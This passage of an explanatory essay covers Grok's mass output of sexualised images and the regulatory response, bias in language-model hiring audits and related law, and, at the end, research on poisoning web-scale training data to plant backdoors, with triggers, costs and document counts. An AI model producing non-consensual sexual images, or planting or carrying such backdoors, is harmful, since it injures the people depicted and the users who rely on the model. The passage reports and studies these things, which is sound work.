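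Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, traced the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and over the following nine it posted some 4.4 million. The reporters and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, separately estimated how many were sexualised:

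| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Dates of those images | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share of all images | At least 41 per cent | About 65 per cent |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

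Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The campaign group's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which probably explains part of the difference. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a third count, also found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. None of these methods could show whether the person in a picture had consented, or how many different people were affected.

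The figures for children are less certain. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the campaign group's table, in which 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised. Of these, 101 probably showed children, which scales up to about 23,000 of the group's total of 4.6 million images. Because the sample contained so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, even if every age was judged correctly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents the middle estimate as a minimum, writing of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. It also treats every sexualised image of a child as illegal abuse material, although the group's definition of sexualised was wider. AI Forensics' figure of 2 per cent is not comparable, because it covers all images, sexualised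 or not, of people whom one of Google's models judged to look 18 or younger.

Even the lowest estimate is very large. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual images of real people, which had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Those videos were more explicit than many of Grok's pictures, but people had to look for them, while Grok's pictures appeared under the victim's own post.

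On 8 January X restricted image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether. When Conger and colleagues published their findings on 22 January, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Its separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

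Courts are now being asked to decide who is to blame. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under consumer protection law, and Virginia's attorney general argued that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied, Rankin reports, that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that people who try to create such material should be prosecuted. It had already taken a user to court. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its case against a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child abuse images. In Britain, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Labour MP Jess Asato has asked for an order compelling xAI to build in permanent safeguards.

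Users made the requests, and some committed crimes, but the company chose to offer the editing tool to everybody and post the results automatically. The volume fell as soon as the company limited access. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images. An image generator can produce such images without having trained on them, so the scandal does not depend on the accusations being true.

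### The British and European cases

Neither of the main regulatory investigations had produced a decision by early December 2026. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal case a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires a social network to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing it, and remove it quickly. The Act was not written with chatbots in mind, and Ofcom (2026) explained the limits of how it applies to them on 3 February. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom considered xAI itself outside its jurisdiction. The case therefore concerns X, where the pictures appeared, and not xAI, which made the model. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok with their own accounts.

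On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It set aside the duties that protect children from harmful content without making any finding on them. Ofcom had found that some unverified accounts could still open age-restricted pornography, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, which would set out its case and let X reply, and it promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to restrict access to the site.

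The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to look for serious risks in their services and reduce them. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok, and whether X sent it a special risk report before adding features that greatly changed the risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The general duties are in Articles 34 and 35 (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The €120 million fine X received in December 2025 came from an earlier case about deceptive design, advertising and researchers' access to data.

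Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that if X could leave Grok out as a separate service, any platform could escape the duty to assess risks by choosing what to include. Her reading of the law seems right, since a chatbot that posts on X under its own account is hard to separate from X.

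A new European Union ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Many of the bikini pictures in the estimates may fall outside this definition. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition before it had enforced its existing rules. The ban lets regulators act directly against a system's maker, which Ofcom could not do, but the existing case has gone ten months without a result, which supports her main complaint.

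### Who decides what is offensive

Few people defend undressing strangers, but people agree much less about jokes, political opinions and words that one group uses about another. The contractors who trained InstructGPT disagreed with one another in about a quarter of their comparisons. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that people who held more racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. A reward model averages such judgements, so what it scores as offensive depends on whom the company hired.

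The argument for stricter limits is that they protect the people whom chatbots insult or depict. These people did not choose to use the chatbot, they can't adjust its settings, and an apology can't undo the spread of a picture that thousands have copied. When a company saves money on safety, they bear the harm. Polite output may not be enough either, because post-training can leave covert prejudice about dialect in place.

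Critics of over-refusal point to other people it harms, such as the historian who needs to quote propaganda or the teenager with a question about sex. They also object that a handful of companies apply their own politics to a billion conversations. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this. It compared models' answers to opinion surveys with those of the American public and found that training on human feedback had moved some models towards the views of liberal and well-educated people. However, multiple-choice surveys are a crude test of how an assistant behaves in conversation, and the models were from 2022 or earlier.

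President Trump took up the complaint in an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites Gemini's historical pictures as an example. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public, but it may affect those products too, because a developer is unlikely to maintain a separate model for one customer. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to avoid, which is itself a political choice. Two weeks earlier, Grok had produced offensive posts after being told not to worry about political correctness.

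In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and was about as capable. This process gives more people a say in the principles, but a majority of Americans can still overlook a minority, and most users of such chatbots live outside the United States.

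It would help to separate disputes over sexual images from disputes over contested opinions, which these arguments tend to mix. A sexual image of an identifiable woman who has not agreed to it harms her regardless of anyone's politics, and a strict limit on such images restricts other users little. A contested opinion has no such victim, and it is usually better for the assistant to answer and for users to be able to see its instructions. The American order allows companies to meet its neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their system prompts. xAI was already publishing Grok's in July 2025, but it said the harmful lines came from outdated code, so disclosure helps only if the published instructions are the ones the model receives.

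## Language models that judge people and the law that applies, from 2023

An assistant that never insults anybody can still discriminate when an employer asks it to assess job applicants. Unlike an insult, discrimination in scoring can't be recognized from a single answer, because a low score looks the same whether or not the applicant deserved it. To detect it, somebody has to give the model two applicants who differ only in, say, their names, and compare the results. People who rank answers for preference training compare replies to the same prompt, so they never see that a different name would have changed the score.

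Since 2023, researchers have run many tests of whether language models judge people differently based on their dialect or name. The results for dialect are consistent, but those for names conflict, partly because the researchers gave the models different tasks.

### One message in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation changes only the grammar and spelling. The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompt never mentioned race. In simplified form,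 they measured this for each word:

association = average of log(probability after the African American English version ÷ probability after the standard version)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 per cent after the dialect version and 1 per cent after the other, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, so the model associates the word with the dialect. The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Of the five adjectives that the older models linked most strongly to the dialect, three ("ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid") were also among the five that Americans had most often chosen for African Americans in surveys published in 1933 and 1951.

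The models also matched speakers to jobs. They were least likely to link African American English with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most likely to link it with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Dialect accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

In a simulated trial, the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who wrote in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of the first group and 22.8 per cent of the second. These figures combine GPT-4 with much weaker models, and no court decides cases this way. But the defendants differed only in their writing, and further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested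 that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor, which had received preference training. They rated the adjectives each model produced from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging speakers by their dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

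The open stereotypes became much more favourable, but the small change in the covert ones could easily be chance. Elsewhere in the paper, Hofmann and colleagues warn that preference training is associated with stronger covert prejudice, a link this comparison does not establish. They suggest that developers filter out open racism because they know to look for it, whereas the usual preference data contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

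The result also appears in later models. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg (2026, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts written in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. They were also 77.4 points less likely to call its tone professional. The second gap is harder to interpret, because many people would call any informal writing unprofessional, whoever wrote it. The hiring question used only 15 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed for the study, so the size of the hiring gap is less certain than its direction.

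When Törnberg used names instead of dialect, every model rated people with Black-associated names as slightly more hireable than people with White-associated names, by 3.1 points on average. He suspects that developers have corrected the bias that auditors most often test for. An employer that checked its software only by changing the names could conclude that it favoured Black applicants, even though it marked down applicants who wrote in African American English.

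Comparing applicants directly may increase a model's dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models released in 2024 rate pairs of tweets in different dialects on 12 traits, first separately and then together. Rating the tweets together generally widened the gap between their ratings, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect grew by about half. The researchers also trained a small Llama model to give both tweets the same rating. The training narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others, and it helped less when the tweets appeared side by side, as applicants do in a ranking.

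### Résumé audits that disagree

Most audits of hiring by language models copy an experiment that economists have long run on human employers. Researchers send out identical applications under different names and count the replies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites one such experiment on human employers, with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

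*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find the résumés most similar to a job description. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) asked chat models whether to interview each applicant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models a similar question about some 6,000 real job advertisements. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate each applicant's salary.

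| | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | White names preferred in 85.1 per cent of tests | Male names preferred in 51.9 per cent of tests, female names in 11.1 |
| Karvonen and Marks | Up to 12 points in favour of Black applicants | In favour of women, generally by less |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 2.1 points in favour of White names | 1.9 points in favour of men |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | From no clear gap to 3.0 points in favour of Black names | From no clear gap to 5.8 points in favour of women |
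| Keita and colleagues | Varies between models | Salaries 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for men |

The 85 per cent in the first row is the share of tests that favoured White applicants. Wilson and Caliskan ran 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations, to see whether one group appeared among the top 10 per cent of résumés significantly more often than the other. A small but consistent advantage counts as much as a large one, so the figure does not mean that a White applicant would beat an equally qualified Black applicant 85 per cent of the time.

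The result also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text collection as the Black names, roughly the ratio of the two groups in the American population. When they used equally common names instead, the models favoured Black names in 51.9 per cent of tests and White names in 22.2 per cent. The models may have been responding partly to how rare a name was. A real applicant with a rare name would still be at a disadvantage, but the fault would be different from a learned bias against Black people.

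Training probably explains some of the remaining difference. Wilson and Caliskan's models were mainly for searching and sorting documents, whereas the chat models had post-training meant to curb open prejudice. Gao and colleagues think this post-training reversed the bias they found in GPT-3.5, and that developers have since moved closer to neutrality. The newest OpenAI model they tested, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap on race or sex. But GPT-3.5 was the only model they tested from before 2024.

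The gaps in that audit came from a small minority of applications. GPT-3.5 gave both applicants the same answer in 94 per cent of 24,024 pairs. The answer was yes for only the White applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.1 per cent of the total.

### What the prompt and the scoring add

Karvonen and Marks found almost no gap when a short prompt told the model not to discriminate. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap went from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Meta's page mentioned people "from all backgrounds", but removing such phrases made little difference.

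Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of applicants. For that test, the researchers had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with an older Claude model because it rejected nearly everybody. The prompts still left out detailed job descriptions, so even these tests were simpler than most real hiring.

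An audit's result also depends on the form of the model's answer. Suppose a model gives one applicant 80.0 points out of 100 and an identical applicant with a different name 80.1. An audit of average scores would show a gap of 0.1 points. If the model instead answered yes or no to interviewing each applicant, both would probably get an interview and the gap would disappear. If it had to choose between them, it might pick the second applicant every time.

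*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open models on 620 invented Australian résumés and showed that forcing models to choose between applicants can create a misleading appearance of severe discrimination. Under forced choice, the models appeared to select applicants from minority backgrounds at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. However, most of the models tended to choose whichever résumé came first. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94 per cent of the time. When the models scored applicants individually, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100.

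Audits also need to measure how much a model's answers change for reasons unrelated to race or sex. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that résumé-search models could react as strongly to edits that revealed nothing about the applicant's group as to edits that did. It is also useful to compare each résumé with a nameless version. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model scored a weak résumé lower whenever it carried a name, whatever race or sex the name suggested.

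Tests of pay and interviews can also give opposite results. Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men in every combination of model and prompt, but their résumés also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", because real references often do. In a smaller experiment with identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from the different descriptions.

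The conflicting audits measured different models doing different jobs, so a company that uses a chat model to choose interviewees and an embedding model to search its files could have both biases at once. The best evidence suggests that recent chat models, when asked a simple yes-or-no question, show small gaps, mostly in favour of Black and female applicants. This evidence is a much weaker guide to a particular employer's software, which needs testing with that employer's own prompt.

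### Instructions, missing names and edited representations

Telling a model to be fair is the easiest remedy and often the only one available. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) points out that companies that rent a model through the developer's servers can't edit its weights or internal activity. But the gaps of up to 12 points in Karvonen and Marks's main experiments appeared even though every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction. These instructions ranged from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

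Reading a model's explanations does not reveal its bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Asking for explanations may even increase bias, according to *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), which used 4,100 résumés designed for Singapore.

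Removing names from résumés still leaves clues to an applicant's background. In Tan and colleagues' résumés, the languages an applicant spoke were enough to reveal ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped to reveal sex. Chen and Xiao therefore listed only English for every applicant and varied a short passage about interests and community work. The models still identified the intended background 75.7 per cent of the time. They were always right when the clues were obvious, but their success rate ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 per cent when the clues were faint. Identifying the background did not noticeably affect the scores they gave, so a model that can infer an applicant's background does not necessarily use it. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, however, models favoured unnamed applicants who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college.

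The third remedy changes how the model represents the applicant. Karvonen and Marks gave a model texts about people of different races and averaged its internal activity for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction for race, *u*, which they scaled to length 1. They also calculated the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, *b*. While the model reads a résumé, the method replaces its internal activity *v* at every layer with

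*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Suppose Black applicants average 2 along this direction and White applicants average 6. The edit sets every applicant's value to the midpoint, 4, and leaves other information in the résumé largely unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex. Unlike steering against toxicity, this edit gives everyone the same neutral value.

In four open models, the edit reduced gaps that had reached 11 points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the résumés that revealed race only through a college, even though the researchers had found the direction using explicit information and names. After the edit, scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 and 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma-3 models.

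This is the most promising of the three remedies for companies that have access to the weights. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on Black and White applicants and on men and women. A model that has stopped using race might still penalise African American English as bad writing, so the edit would need a separate test for dialect.

### Mobley v. Workday

Courts have begun to consider whether a company that sells hiring software is responsible when the software discriminates. Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American supplier of personnel software, in a federal court in California in February 2023. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) summarises his claim that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026) reports his allegation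 that the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions. American employment law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday argued that it was none of these. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it. In July 2024 she rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, but ruled that it could be liable as an agent if employers had delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it. Otherwise, she reasoned, an employer could escape the law by having a supplier make its decisions. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving those of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking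 rule disadvantages a protected group.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's software had screened out since September 2020 could ask to join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the group could be very large. In this preliminary order, Lin found the applicants similar enough to notify them of the case because they all challenged the same recommendation system, but did not find that the system disadvantaged them.

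Workday later asked the court to dismiss further claims, including claims under California law. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called Workday's argument against applying the state's civil rights law "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every other state instead. In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Gao and colleagues say the surviving claims cover Black applicants, women and older workers, while Sunil (2026), in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, also lists disability.

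All of these remain allegations. At this stage a judge considers whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, would break the law. The résumé audits can't settle the case either, because none of them tested Workday's software. To win, the applicants will need evidence of how it scored real people, which only Workday and its customers have. Even so, since the 2024 ruling on agents, other suppliers can no longer assume that only their customers will face a claim.

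### Audit laws in New York and Colorado

New York City has enforced a specific rule for hiring software, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that uses software to replace or substantially assist human judgement in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

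impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most often selected group

If the software selects 30 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another, the ratio for the first is 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software. It also requires no figures for age or disability, two of the grounds on which Mobley is suing.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough for the law to apply. The city had relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants seldom know that software rejected them. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had received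 only two complaints in two years. City officials had found one possible violation among 32 companies, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025) note in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that few laws require audits. Colorado planned to go further than New York. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. Supporters wanted companies to look for discrimination before it harmed anyone, since an individual applicant can rarely detect it. Businesses objected that the duties were vague and too costly for small firms.

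The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law mainly gives people the right to be told when software has influenced a decision, to have unfavourable results explained and to be offered human review. Those rights could help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they are less useful against the bias found in the résumé audits, because an explanation doesn't show a rejected applicant how the software treated everyone else.

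### Europe's rule on training data

The European Union regulates the data used to develop AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Its AI Act classes software for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of such systems to document where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned them, and what they assume the data measure. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take suitable steps to prevent them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

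A good datasheet would include much of this, but the AI Act makes it compulsory. The fairness measures require sensitive data such as ethnicity, and Article 10 also allows providers to use such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendment that banned undressing apps also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission argued that companies could not comply properly because the technical standards were late. Civil rights groups replied that the delay leaves people exposed to systems already in use.

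Article 10 will be harder to apply to a supplier that builds hiring software on somebody else's language model. The supplier can examine its own résumés and test results, but it has probably never seen the pretraining text from which the model learned its associations with African American English. Testing the finished system in several dialects would be more informative than documenting data that the supplier can't inspect.

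### The US federal retreat

American federal agencies have moved in the opposite direction. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An applicant must first show that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by proving it is job-related and necessary for the business, but the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

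On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints about employers, then decided to close the pending cases that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. In another executive order that month, Trump criticised Colorado's original Act by name, claiming that it might force AI models to give false answers to avoid different results for different groups.

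The administration argues that disparate-impact law presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ, even if nobody intended it and everyone had the same opportunity. It says this gives employers a reason to select people by race to avoid lawsuits, which is itself discrimination. The audits that found models favouring Black and female applicants give this concern some support. In June 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that White and male employees need no more evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination claim, so an employer could face a lawsuit over bias in either direction.

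Civil rights groups answer that intent to discriminate is very hard to prove and that many harmful practices don't involve it. The orders did not repeal the 1991 law, and private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue. But few rejected applicants can afford a lawyer and a statistician, so many depended on the agencies to investigate for them.

For software, the case for keeping disparate-impact enforcement is stronger than the case for ending it. The hospital model that used spending to measure illness would probably not have violated a law that banned only intentional discrimination. The administration's objection is fair when people treat an unequal result as proof of discrimination. Existing law does not treat it as proof, because it lets the employer show that the practice measures something the job requires.

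## Poisoning large language models through the web and shared models, from 2023

A supplier that cannot inspect a language model's pretraining text for prejudice also cannot check it for poisoned data. Since 2023, researchers have found that an outsider could corrupt part of a web-scale training set for very little money, and that a few hundred documents may be enough to plant a simple backdoor. Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments, and no public evidence confirms that poisoned data or weights have caused a language model in ordinary use to harm anyone.

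### Expired web addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

Hundreds of papers had studied what poison does once it is in the training data, but few had examined how an attacker would get it there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten large image collections, including LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. These collections contain only links and captions, so each user has to download the images, perhaps years after the collection's makers looked at them. Some of the domain names expire in the meantime, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it.

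At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. To find out whether anyone would still have downloaded poisoned images, the researchers bought several expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests, returning only an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

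They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. In 60 per cent of trials, the model misclassified the one image they targeted. The experiment is more realistic than earlier work that let the attacker choose the labels, because here the attacker could not change the captions.

Many developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that copy. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5 per cent of English articles. They also estimated that the Wikipedia editions in 22 of the 35 other languages they studied were easier to poison than the English one. They changed no articles, and they expect that bans and limits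 on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

The maintainers of the image collections responded quickly. Six collections now publish a hash for each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes. The researchers added an option to the most popular download program to check these hashes. The check stops an attacker who buys an address after the hashes are recorded, but not one whose picture was already there. It also rejects many harmless pictures that websites have resized or recompressed. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 collection that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three newer collections appeared without hashes after the paper's first release. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking snapshots in random order or holding each one back for a day so that editors could clean it, and they passed these proposals on.

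### 250 documents

Earlier experiments on pretraining usually measured poison as a share of the data, often 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could realistically place. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would work instead.

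The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The models received about 20 tokens of text per weight, except for some of the smaller ones, which received half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination three times. The documents paired a trigger with gibberish so that the model would learn to write nonsense after the trigger.

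With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, which gives the share for the largest model:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016 per cent

In the 600-million-weight model, with its standard amount of text, the same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the data, about 22 times their share in the larger model, but the backdoor was no stronger. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may cancel out the dilution. The trigger's near absence from clean text probably also matters. In a spam filter, every extra legitimate message containing a given word weakens an attack on that word, but web pages without the trigger don't train a language model to stop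 responding to it.

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and a user would notice it at once. The researchers chose it because they could measure it in a model without post-training. They also tested a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. Its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened it, at a rate that depended on how the poison was spread through the data. The researchers didn't test whether either backdoor would survive post-training.

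The researchers came closer to a useful attack in a separate experiment, where they added poisoned examples to post-training data so that an assistant would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned ones needed. However, developers usually collect this data privately, so an attacker would need an insider, such as a contractor who writes example answers.

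### Web comments as a way in

The 250 documents were already in the training set when the experiment began. Outside a laboratory, a crawler has to collect the poisoned page, and the page then has to survive filters that discard most web text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment on someone else's website would reach the training set in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

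They found comments on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, the public archive that supplies much pretraining text. They then replaced the comments in their own copies with poison and ran the pages through the software that prepared an open training set. The poisoned comment survived the extraction of plain text in 71.9 per cent of cases, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the filters:

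0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible for automated commenting software. But the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 pages with a poisoned comment would carry only a small fraction as much poison. The researchers posted nothing on live websites and acknowledge that spam defences could lower the real rate. They also ruled out advertisements as a route, because the crawler does not capture their text.

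The team also pretrained small models on comments that favoured one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these comments made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, a model with 1.3 billion weights chose the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Clean post-training removed most of the effect, leaving the poisoned model at 54.0 per cent and the clean model at 51.3 per cent. The smallest models kept more of the bias than the larger ones.

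### From gibberish to commands

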